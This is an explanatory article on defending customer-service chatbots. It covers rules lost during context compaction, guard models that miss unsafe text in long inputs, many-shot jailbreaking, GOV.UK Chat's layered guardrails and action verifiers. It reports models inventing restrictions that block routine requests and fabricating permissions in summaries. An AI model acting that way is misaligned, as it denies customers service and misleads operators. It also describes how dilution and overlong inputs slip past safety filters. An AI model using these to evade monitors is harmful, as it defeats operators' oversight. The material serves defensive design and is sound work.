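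A summary can also keep the rules intact but report a permission that nobody gave. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?*, Chu (2026) looked for this in record-keeping, reporting and coding tasks with no attacker. Two small open models wrote false permissions into 0.1% and 1.3% of their summaries, and invented restrictions in 1.2% and 2.4%. These rates are probably underestimates, because Chu checked only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged. In one example, a summary recorded a colleague's approval but not that the colleague had later withdrawn it.

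Replacing the false permissions with neutral text cut unauthorised actions from 24 to 7 in 120 runs, although the effect was smaller in a later set. Adding a correct statement of what was allowed only partly overrode a false approval Chu had planted. Even if a shop pins the rule that late refunds need a manager's approval, the chatbot might still pay one because the summary mentions an approval that doesn't exist. The payment software should look for the approval in the shop's own records.

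Invented restrictions are a nuisance for honest customers because the chatbot may tell them that a routine request needs approval. Chu's system prompt originally contained the vague sentence "Some actions need approval." Replacing it with a sentence that explained where approval requirements come from cut invented restrictions from 1.8% to 0.3% of summaries on new tasks.

### Coding agents that lost rules and kept their scores

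Chen's conversations were short and artificial. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, October 2026) studied stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, on much longer tasks. In one benchmark, ProgramBench, the agent has to rebuild an existing program from scratch. The first user message contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original, must not access the internet, and must write an original implementation.

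Although the models were explicitly asked to include constraints that should persist, the first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Each summary builds on the previous one, so a lost rule is not recovered. Results varied greatly between models, with Claude Opus 4.6 omitting an average of 0.51 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 omitting 1.76 and the older GPT-5.3-Codex omitting 2.73.

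Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did about equally well on tasks whether the software compacted at 160,000 tokens or at 380,000. GPT-5.3-Codex scored lower with early compaction on PaperBench, a test of replicating research papers, at about 0.38 compared with 0.60 for late compaction. An operator that monitors only how many cases its chatbot resolves could therefore miss the loss of rules.

These results confirm that good models lose rules in realistic work, but not that the models then break those rules more often. After a summary dropped a rule, the agent broke it before the next compaction in 0.6% of cases, compared with 0.3% when the summary kept it. With only 26 violations in total, the difference could easily be due to chance. Many of Claude's violations also came before the first compaction.

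The setting probably explains much of the contrast with Chen's 38%. A coding agent has a fixed goal, and nobody asks it to cheat. Its progress is saved in files it can reread after a compaction. A support bot can likewise look up an order, but a rule given in the chat may exist nowhere else, and the customer may ask the bot to break it in the next message.

Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions in which people gave instructions as they went along, which is closer to customer service. The summaries lost 6% of the instructions about what to build, 36% of those about how to work and 37% of those about what to leave alone. A ban on promising refunds is more like the last group. Overall, 81% of the instructions survived, and losing one again had no clear effect on the agents' later violations.

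### Shorter context or safer rules

Compacting a long conversation can save an operator many tokens. In the kettle shop's fifty-turn conversation, replacing every ten exchanges with a 500-token summary would cut the tokens read from about 540,000 to about 180,000, including what the summariser reads. Pinning a 47-token rule after each compaction would add only about 1% to that total, even though the model rereads the rule on every later turn.

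The real saving may be smaller because, as *Beyond Token Savings* (2026) points out, rewriting the history can prevent the provider from reusing work it has already done on an unchanged beginning, and each summary requires an extra model call.

It is unclear how often to compact. Wang and colleagues found that summaries of 10,000-token conversations kept up to about 90% of users' instructions, and that the share fell as conversations got longer. That favours compacting early, but doing so means compacting more often, and Chen found that losses build up with each round, as did Salle and colleagues.

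Many support bots could avoid the problem by not compacting. The kettle shop's conversation would need more than 300 exchanges to fill a window of 128,000 tokens, and few customers will stay that long. If retrieved documents take up most of the space, the software can remove old tool results and leave the customer's messages alone, which Microsoft lists among its gentler strategies. Removing them is a poor choice for a bot that gets its rules from those documents, unless the software pins the rules first.

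Operators who let a hosted service manage the conversation history don't have these choices. Microsoft (2026) notes that developers who do this don't have to think about compaction but can't control it either. They can still keep essential rules in the system prompt and test whether the chatbot follows them after compaction. Chen's method, which is easy to copy, is to make the same forbidden request before and after a compaction, with the rule stored in the same place as in the live chatbot, and compare the tool calls.

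## Long inputs: guard models that miss what they should catch

Suppose a customer of the kettle shop pastes six months of emails about a warranty claim into the chat. A guard model has to check the emails before the main model reads them, but guard models perform much worse on long texts than on short ones. *LongGuard* (Chen, Wu and Hu, August 2026) measured the difference.

### How far detection falls

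The researchers took short user prompts and chatbot replies, labelled safe or unsafe, from 17 public safety benchmarks. They surrounded each one with neutral text from English Wikipedia to reach one of eight lengths, from 256 to 32,768 words (very roughly 44,000 tokens). This gave 30,400 samples.

They then used 13 open guard models to classify the samples. They count these as 15 because two models have both a strict and a loose setting. The table shows the share of unsafe texts that some of the models detected. The average covers all 13, using the strict setting for the two models that have both.

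| Guard model | 256 words | 1,024 words | 4,096 words | 32,768 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 83.7% | 81.6% | 81.3% | 68.9% |
| PolyGuard 7B | 91.9% | 89.2% | 87.0% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen 8B (strict) | 87.9% | 84.6% | 80.0% | 33.5% |
| Llama Guard 4 12B | 55.5% | 25.1% | 9.1% | 7.3% |
| WildGuard 7B | 86.4% | 76.3% | 13.7% | 0.1% |
| Average of 13 models | 76.0% | 63.7% | 44.9% | 25.1% |

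More than half of the average fall in detection had happened by 4,096 words, a length that a customer with a complicated complaint could easily paste in. The choice of model also matters a lot. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard detected more at the longest length than Meta's Llama Guard 4 did at the shortest.

On average, the models flagged harmless texts about as often at the longest length as at the shortest. An operator who monitors only complaints about blocked messages would therefore see no sign that the guard model had stopped working.

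WildGuard's 0.1% is partly due to formatting. At the longest length, about 40% of its answers didn't follow the required format, and the researchers counted these as errors. In a live chatbot, the operator's software should hold back any message whose verdict it can't read.

The samples are artificial, but the problem also appeared when real chatbot conversations replaced Wikipedia as the surrounding text, with average detection by six of the models falling from 68.7% to 27.3%. A bigger limitation for the kettle shop is that the benchmarks contain generally harmful content, while most of the shop's rules concern requests that an ordinary content filter would classify as harmless. The study doesn't show how well a guard model would detect a dishonest refund claim in an input of any length.

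### Diluted attention

A guard model could miss an unsafe passage because the input is long or because the passage is a small part of it. To separate these explanations, Chen and colleagues replaced the neutral text with more copies of the unsafe passage. Detection then fell by about 18 points, from 85.4% to 67.5%, compared with 51 points when the added text was neutral. They conclude that dilution is the main cause. That seems right, but length matters too, since detection still fell about a third as much without dilution. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) likewise found that general-purpose models performed worse when harmful content was a very small share of a prompt.

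The researchers then looked inside six of the guard models. They measured attention at the last token before the verdict, where the model computes a score, ℓ, for each possible answer:

margin = ℓ(unsafe) − ℓ(safe)

The model flags the text if the margin is positive. From the shortest samples to the longest, attention to the unsafe passage fell by a factor of three to five, and the margin shrank with it, often by enough to change whether the text was flagged. The share of the text taken up by a passage of fixed length fell much more, by a factor of 128, so the models were still picking the passage out to some extent.

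Li and colleagues suspected that a similar loss of attention causes instruction drift, but the evidence is stronger for guard models. When Chen and colleagues let the guard models attend only to the unsafe passage in long samples, detection rose from 47.8% to 70.2%. It fell to 24.0% when they kept the same amount of neutral text instead, so shortening the text wasn't enough by itself to improve detection.

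A small number of attention heads account for much of the detection of unsafe passages. Multiplying their attention to the passage by eight raised detection by 6.4 points, while doing the same to randomly chosen heads had almost no effect. Removing the surrounding text, however, recovered much more detection than boosting these heads did.

The models' training probably explains some of the weakness. Chen and colleagues note that developers train and test guard models almost entirely on short texts. Average prompt length ranged from 8 to 182 words across the 17 benchmarks their study drew on. Some developers have started to test on longer material. *AprielGuard* (2025) describes a guard model tested on retrieved documents, long message threads and incident reports.

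### Small reading windows

All of those guard models at least received the whole text. Some popular filters can't read that much at once. Meta's *Llama Prompt Guard 2 86M*, the model card for a small classifier that detects injections and jailbreaks, gives a context window of 512 tokens, or under 400 words. By contrast, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a maximum input of 922,000 tokens, about 1,800 times as much, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* gives a context window of one million. Even the small Claude Haiku 5.5 has a million-token window on Anthropic's paid chat plans, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*

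Meta advises developers to split longer inputs into segments and scan them in parallel. An input of 100,000 tokens makes

100,000 / 512 ≈ 195.3

or 196 segments, since the last one is only partly full. If the software blocks an input whenever the classifier flags any segment, even a rare mistake becomes a common one. The chance of at least one false alarm follows the same formula as the chance that at least one of many attacks succeeds. At a false alarm rate of 0.1% per segment, and if errors are independent, the classifier would flag 1 − 0.999¹⁹⁶, or about 18%, of harmless 100,000-token inputs.

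Meta reports that in its own test, the classifier detects 97.5% of jailbreaks with a false alarm rate of 1%. If that false alarm rate applied to each segment, about 86% of harmless inputs of this length would trigger an alarm. To keep the false alarm rate for the whole input at 1%, the classifier could raise only one false alarm in about 19,500 harmless segments.

Real errors are correlated. A classifier that wrongly flags one page of a warranty document will probably wrongly flag the next page too, so the false alarms fall on fewer inputs. The true figures are therefore probably lower, but a false alarm rate that seems tiny for a short message can still be far too high for a long document.

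Scanning also takes time. On the Nvidia A100 chip Meta used, each segment took 92.4 milliseconds, so scanning 196 segments one after another would take about 18 seconds. Scanning them in parallel is faster but needs more computing capacity at once.

Hosted filters also limit input length. According to Microsoft's *Prompt Shields* documentation, a preview version of its injection filter accepts at most 10,000 characters per call, very roughly 2,500 tokens, and returns an error for anything longer. The injection filter in Google Cloud's Model Armor service screens up to 65,536 tokens. Older versions of Google's documentation apparently give limits of 10,000 and 2,000 tokens, so the limit seems to have risen.

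What a filter does beyond its limit matters as much as the limit. The version with the 2,000-token limit warned that longer inputs made detection less accurate and produced no error. Today, if Model Armor finds nothing in an input over the limit, it reports that it skipped the check instead of reporting "no match found". The operator's software has to distinguish between these results, because software that blocks only positive matches will pass every message the filter skipped.

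### Long contexts that change the chatbot

A long input can also affect the main model directly. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) reported that a prompt with many examples of unwanted behaviour could make a model imitate them, despite its safety training. A few examples had no such effect, but beyond a certain number, harmful answers became more likely as examples were added. The increase followed a power law, so each doubling of the number of examples changed the measured effect by the same proportion.

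Anthropic found the same pattern when models learned harmless tasks from examples in the prompt. This makes the attack hard to remove by training, because learning from examples is part of what makes a model useful. Training a model to refuse such prompts only increased the number of examples the attack needed. Classifying and modifying the prompt before it reached the model worked better, in one case cutting the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

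The models in that research are now old, and results on later ones are mixed. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) still found an effect in small open models. The attack success rate against Qwen2.5 7B rose from 22.0% to 39.5% as the number of examples grew from 32 to 256, but Llama 3.1 8B was most vulnerable at 64, so adding examples didn't always make the attack more effective. Adding one fixed example of safe behaviour just before the model replied kept success rates stable across all lengths. This resembles policy re-injection, but uses an example instead of a rule.

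In a follow-up test on GPT-5.6 Sol, *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) reported a success rate of 0% for many-shot prompts. OpenAI's filters blocked the prompts before they reached the model, so the result shows that a check on long inputs can stop a well-known attack, but not whether the model itself would have resisted. The filters targeted dangerous requests about biology and computer security, so a shop can't expect them to enforce its refund policy.

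Long inputs can also change a model's behaviour when they contain no examples to imitate. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave four models harmful tasks along with up to 200,000 tokens of irrelevant text. GPT-5 continued to refuse most of the tasks. GPT-4.1 nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's refusal rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the abstract, but only by half according to the results section.

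The lower refusal rate didn't make Grok 4 Fast more dangerous in this test, because at 200,000 tokens it could no longer complete even harmless tasks. That failure is itself a problem for a company chatbot. Hadeliya and colleagues found severe losses of ability at 100,000 tokens in models with advertised context windows of one or two million, so an operator shouldn't assume that a model works well throughout its advertised window.

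### Splitting the text or sharpening attention

Chen and colleagues propose two ways to improve an existing guard model without retraining it. One, chunked detection, splits the text into pieces of 64 to 512 words, checks each piece and flags the whole text if any piece is unsafe. An unsafe passage then makes up a larger share of what the model reads at once.

Attention sharpening keeps the text whole and changes the few attention heads that are best at finding unsafe passages. The software divides these heads' raw scores by a number below 1 before turning them into attention weights. If that number is 0.5, a token that had three times the weight of another gets nine times the weight. Sharpening requires access to the model's internals, so it doesn't work for a filter that the operator rents as a service, while chunking works with almost any guard model.

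Both methods run the ordinary check first and do the extra work only if that check finds nothing. They also adjust their settings to the length of the text. The table gives averages for six guard models on the study's main benchmark. The F1 score combines the share of unsafe texts detected with the share of alarms that were correct, with 100 as the best possible score.

| Method | F1 score | Harmless texts flagged | Tokens processed at 32,768 words |
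|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model alone | 64.9 | 16.9% | 1× |
| With attention sharpening | 76.4 | 21.9% | 1.76× |
| With chunked detection | 82.0 | 29.4% | 2.94× |

Chunking detects more but takes more computation, and its false alarms grow with the number of pieces because each piece is another chance for one. With fixed 512-word pieces, the models flagged 14.2% of harmless 256-word texts and 34.9% of harmless 32,768-word texts. With 64-word pieces, they flagged 75.5% of the longest harmless texts. These figures are probably higher than a shop would see, because some of the benchmarks consist of harmless requests chosen to look suspicious. Still, a shop that blocked even 5% of honest customers would soon get complaints.

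The gains also depend on the guard model. Averaged over five benchmarks, chunking improved Nvidia's NemotronGuard V3 by 40 points and did nothing for PolyGuard, which was already good at reading long texts. An operator that can choose its guard model should probably start with one that handles long texts well. If false alarms are still a problem, the software could send a flagged piece to a larger model or a person to check before it blocks the customer.

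### A cap on input length

The operator can also refuse long messages. Anthropic called a shorter context window the simplest way to prevent many-shot jailbreaking entirely, but preferred a solution that let users keep the benefits of long inputs. Those benefits matter less in a customer-service bot than in a general assistant.

Suppose the kettle shop limits each message to 2,000 tokens, or about 1,500 words. The small Meta classifier can then cover a message in four segments. At a false alarm rate of 1% per segment, it would flag about 4% of harmless messages at that limit, compared with 86% at 100,000 tokens. Ordinary code enforces the limit, so no message can persuade the chatbot to lift it. The limit also keeps the bill down. At the prices OpenAI lists for GPT-6 Astra, which double for inputs above 272,000 tokens, a single input of the model's maximum length would cost over $18, excluding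 the reply.

Capping message length doesn't make a guard model reliable. The models in the LongGuard study missed about a quarter of unsafe texts at 256 words and over a third at 1,024. The cap also doesn't limit the length of a conversation or a retrieved document. To avoid Eurostar's mistake of checking only the latest message, an operator can check each message and document separately on arrival and store the approved text on its own server. Having the guard model read the whole context at once would bring back the dilution problem. Checking the last few messages together as well would catch some requests that look harmless one at a time. The operator also needs a limit on the total context, preferably measured in tokens rather than turns.

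A cap on input length most affects customers with complicated problems. Someone disputing a warranty claim may need to paste in an email thread, a contract or a fault report, and would have to shorten it without knowing which details matter. Some people also find it hard to write a short summary, especially in a second language. A limit measured in bytes is stricter for some languages than for others because non-English characters take up more bytes, as Google Cloud notes about one of its filters.

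If the shop sets a cap, its software should reject an overlong message and tell the customer the limit. Silently cutting the message would leave the customer thinking the chatbot had read all of it. Cutting only the guard model's copy would be worse, because the main model would read unchecked text. The shop could offer an upload form for long documents and have staff read them. This is slower than a chat window but better suited to a disputed claim.

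## Layered design: the checks in GOV.UK Chat

GOV.UK Chat, the British government's public chatbot, also limits the length of a question, among other checks. The Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs the GOV.UK website, has published much of the design, so outsiders can follow a question through each stage.

The Government Digital Service (GDS) built the first prototype in 2023 and ran two public pilots. It officially launched the chatbot in the GOV.UK mobile app on 14 May 2026, after a quiet release in March. By then, more than 7,800 people had asked over 15,000 questions, according to GDS's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026). In August 2026 the chatbot was available to all users of the app, but GDS's *Designing GOV.UK Chat for the GOV.UK app* (2026) still called it experimental.

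### A question's route through the system

When a new parent asks GOV.UK Chat what help the government gives with childcare, software that uses no AI first searches the question for anything that looks like an email address, phone number or card number. If it finds one, it rejects the question. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) describes this check in *GOV.UK Chat*, a transparency record published in October 2025.

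A language model then checks whether the question looks like a jailbreak attempt and returns "pass" or "fail". Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes this check, which is meant to catch attempts to misuse the chatbot or expose its prompts. A model also sorts questions by the user's intent, such as greeting the chatbot, requesting advice or asking something that government guidance can answer. This model can choose only from a fixed set of ways to respond.

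For the childcare question, the software searches an index of about 100,000 GOV.UK pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages. It gives the best matches to the model, with instructions to answer only from them and to cite them. Before the parent sees the answer, the software uses a separate model call to check it against a numbered list of rules on matters such as personal data, advice on anything illegal and political rhetoric. The model either approves the answer or lists the numbers of the rules it breaks.

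The table shows what one would expect each part to stop and miss, given this design.

| Part of the system | What it can stop | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern search | Contact details and card numbers in common formats | Names, or numbers written as words |
| Jailbreak check | Questions that look like attacks | An attack spread over several innocent-looking questions |
| Sorting of questions | Greetings, requests for advice and off-topic requests | An improper request worded as a question about guidance |
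| Official sources only | Instructions planted by strangers in reviews or web pages | Errors in the official pages |
| Rules for the answer | Forbidden content, however the attack got in | A wrong answer that breaks no rule |

Restricting GOV.UK Chat to official sources probably protects it from indirect injection better than any filter could, because an attacker would normally have to get text published on GOV.UK. Few companies can restrict their sources this much.

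The chatbot also takes no actions for the user, so a successful attack could produce an embarrassing or misleading answer but couldn't change anybody's benefits claim.

### One call or several

The Government Digital Service (GDS) added the check on answers after its testers found problems that better prompt wording seemed unable to fix. Its *Output guardrails* (2024) records the three options GDS considered in July 2024.

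One option was a separate model call for each rule. This would show which rule had failed and allow a different model for each, but it would be slower, more expensive and use more of the provider's rate limit, the number of calls GDS could make per minute. Another option was a single call covering every rule, which would be cheaper, but a long, complicated prompt is more likely to go wrong. The last was to train a model for the job. GDS expected this to be accurate, but it would need many examples and repeated training.

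GDS chose the single call, using OpenAI's GPT-4o, because it had a deadline for its first live pilot and the single call had been accurate enough in tests. A single call also uses fewer tokens, because it includes the answer only once. With ten rules of 200 tokens each and a 400-token answer, it would use 2,400 input tokens, compared with 6,000 for ten separate calls.

GDS was particularly concerned about the chatbot refusing harmless questions. It noted that missed violations would also be bad for users but considered them "acceptable in a closed pilot". The chatbot is now public, so that reasoning no longer applies, although GDS did more safety testing with the UK's AI Security Institute before the release.

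The Government Digital Service (GDS) publishes the chatbot's code but keeps the prompts private. *Open sourcing GOV.UK Chat* (GDS, 2025) reports that jailbreak tests showed that seeing the prompts would give an attacker a significant advantage. The private files include the prompts for the checks, which would show an attacker what to avoid. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the argument in the Eurostar case that leaking a system prompt does little harm.

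### 508 attempts in the pilots

People tried to jailbreak GOV.UK Chat 508 times during the two pilots, and the guardrails stopped every attempt, according to the Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026). Users asked about 26,500 questions, so if each attempt was a single question, roughly one in fifty was a jailbreak attempt.

This is a good result, but it doesn't show that the chatbot is secure. Even if the 508 attempts were a random sample of possible attacks, the true success rate could be as high as 0.6%, at 95% confidence. The count may also leave out successful attacks that nobody recognised. It probably combines results from two different systems, because GDS moved from OpenAI's models to Anthropic's Claude during development.

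Before the first pilot, the Government Digital Service (GDS) admitted in *GOV.UK Chat* (2024) that its own testers had jailbroken the chatbot and that more jailbreaks remained possible. DSIT reports that later tests found the system resilient overall but couldn't guarantee that every attack would fail.

### Delay and unanswered questions

An answer took 10.7 seconds on average. The checks cause only part of this delay, since the main model also needs time to write, but a full answer requires at least four calls to a language model: the jailbreak check, the sorting, the answer and the check on the answer. GDS would like to display each answer as the model writes it, which users liked in tests, but says it would first have to redesign some of the guardrails. A check that runs on the finished answer would be too late to block sentences the user has already read.

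The chatbot answered 88% of in-scope questions. The guardrails don't explain all of the other 12%, because some questions were ambiguous and some guidance is hard to find. According to Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), the chatbot gives a partial answer when it can't find a complete one. That seems better than a refusal for someone trying to find out about childcare, as long as the answer makes clear what is missing.

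### Three layers against one

The pilot figures cover the whole system and don't measure how much each check contributes. Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) compared defences directly in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*. They built a customer-support chatbot that retrieved passages from 500 product documents and FAQs, and attacked it through both user messages and the documents.

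The first layer compares the user's message with known attack phrases, then runs a small classifier to catch unfamiliar wording. The second layer scans retrieved passages, labels each part of the context as coming from the operator, the documents or the user, and tells the model to follow an instruction hierarchy. The third layer checks the reply for harmful content, close similarity to the system prompt and departures from the chatbot's usual manner.

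| Defence | Average attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 71.4% |
| Best defence with a single layer | 38.6% |
| An existing guardrail system | 35.1% |
| All three layers | 11.3% |

The layers together reduced attack success by more than the sum of their separate contributions. This is surprising because a later layer can only stop attacks that the earlier ones missed, so the gains from separate layers usually overlap. One possible reason is that these layers share information. If the first layer flags a message as suspicious but does not block it, the last layer can use that warning to send the reply to a person for review.

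The three layers added a median delay of 61 milliseconds, far less than a call to a large model usually takes. They also blocked 4.8% of harmless questions. At that rate, GOV.UK Chat would have refused about 720 of its first 15,000 questions.

The results probably overstate how well the framework works, and even in these tests about one attack in nine succeeded. The researchers used GPT-4o to paraphrase their attacks, then split the collection into training and test sets. Unless they kept each attack and its paraphrases in the same set, the classifier may have trained on close copies of the test attacks. The paper also explains the origin of only 2,240 of its 2,840 attacks. The researchers did not adapt any attacks to the defences, and the three models they tested (GPT-4o, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B) are old.

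The framework ranks retrieved documents above the user. This makes sense for official guidance, but it would be risky for a shop because a stranger's product review would have more authority than the customer.

### Checking an action before it happens

Checking the reply isn't enough once a chatbot can act, because it may act before the reply is ready. This could soon matter for GOV.UK Chat, because the Government Digital Service (2025) is exploring whether the chatbot could carry out simple transactions for users.

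*POLICYGUARD* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) tested a check that comes earlier. Whenever a support agent proposes a tool call that would change something, such as cancelling a booking, a second model reads the company's policy, the whole conversation and a checklist for that tool. It marks each requirement as met or not met. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent an explanation of what is missing, for example that the customer hasn't yet confirmed the price. Calls that only look something up skip the check.

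The verifier and the agent were the same model. The researchers ran each of tau²-bench's 50 airline tasks four times and counted a task as passed only if all four runs succeeded. In 24 of the tasks, the agent had to refuse something the policy forbids. The table also includes ToolGuard, an earlier system in which code generated from the policy checks the tool call's details but can't read the conversation.

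| Agent | All tasks, no verifier | All tasks, ToolGuard | All tasks, PolicyGuard | Refusal tasks, no verifier | Refusal tasks, PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 46% | 52% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 58% | 78% | 96% | 100% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 44% | 60% | 75% | 100% |

ToolGuard made two of the three agents worse because it blocked too many legitimate changes. Many airline rules depend on what the customer has said, so a booking call that is wrong before the customer confirms can be correct afterwards.

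Kang and colleagues prove that hiding the conversation from a guard has an unavoidable cost. Let A be the proposed call, H the history of the conversation, and p the probability that the call complies with the policy given both. A guard that sees only A and estimates this probability has a mean squared error of at least

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The first term is the uncertainty that remains even with the full conversation, and the second is the extra error from not having it. Suppose half of all identical booking calls follow a clear confirmation. A guard given the conversation can be right every time, but one given only the call can do no better than estimate 50% each time, for an error of 0.25.

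A test without the checklist supports this. When the researchers removed the dialogue from the verifier's input, GPT 5.4 completed none of its 104 runs of tasks that required a legitimate change, compared with 26% when the dialogue was included.

The benefit was much smaller in retail and telecoms, where GPT 5.4 with PolicyGuard passed just one more of the 114 tasks in each. The airline test is also small, and its gains are statistically clearer for the three agents combined than for each separately.

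The verifier adds a model call for each proposed change and lengthens conversations. On tasks that required a legitimate change, GPT 5.4 needed about four turns more than the usual 19. Using the smaller GPT 5.4 mini as the verifier cut the cost per run by about 13% but halved the 12-point gain.

PolicyGuard checks only tool calls, so it wouldn't have stopped the Chevrolet dealer's bot from offering a car for one dollar. An operator would need a check on replies to prevent that.

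### When two layers fail together

An obvious objection to all this is that the second model can be fooled in the same way as the first. Whether it helps depends on how often the two fail on the same attacks. If two checks miss a share p₁ and p₂ of attacks, the share that gets past both is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. Suppose each misses 10%. If their failures are independent, only 1% of attacks get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, the figure is 5.5%. If both always miss the same attacks, it is 10%, and the second check is useless.

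Two models are likely to fail together if they had similar training and read the same persuasive text. In the October 2025 pilot, GOV.UK Chat used Claude Sonnet 4 to sort questions, write answers and check them, so an attack that exploits a weakness in that model might work at several stages. An attacker might also get the model writing the answer to include text that misleads the checker. In OpenAI's tests on GPT-5-Mini, adding a second model to check replies only halved the attack success rate per attempt.

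Using the same model twice can still help if the second copy has a different job. GPT 5.4 passed 18 of the 24 refusal tasks with no review, and 20 when Kang and colleagues had it review its own proposed calls using the same policy and checklist. With a separate copy as the verifier, it passed all 24. The agent's job is to satisfy a customer, while the verifier only has to compare one proposed action with a list, which may be why they didn't make the same mistakes.

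Most of those simulated customers weren't trying to deceive anyone. When the customer falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved the request, the share of refusal tasks passed fell from 100% to 87.5% with PolicyGuard and stayed at 75% without it. The verifier still helped, but it relies on the conversation, where customers can make false claims.

Layers are less likely to fail together when they check different things or reach their decisions in different ways. GOV.UK Chat's pattern search can miss a phone number written in words, but persuasive text can't stop it from matching one in the usual format. Persuasive text also can't change the result of an authorisation check in code, such as one that looks up a supervisor's approval in the company's records. An operator could also use another company's model as the verifier because it might have different weaknesses, but Kang and colleagues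 didn't test this.

False alarms add up across layers, as they do across the segments of a long input. If three checks each wrongly blocked 2% of questions and their errors were independent, together they would wrongly block almost 6%.

Operators can measure how often the checks miss the same attacks by running every check on every test attack, even after one has blocked it. If two checks each miss 10% of the attacks and 8% get past both, the second stops only a fifth of what the first lets through. A different kind of check would probably be a better use of the money.
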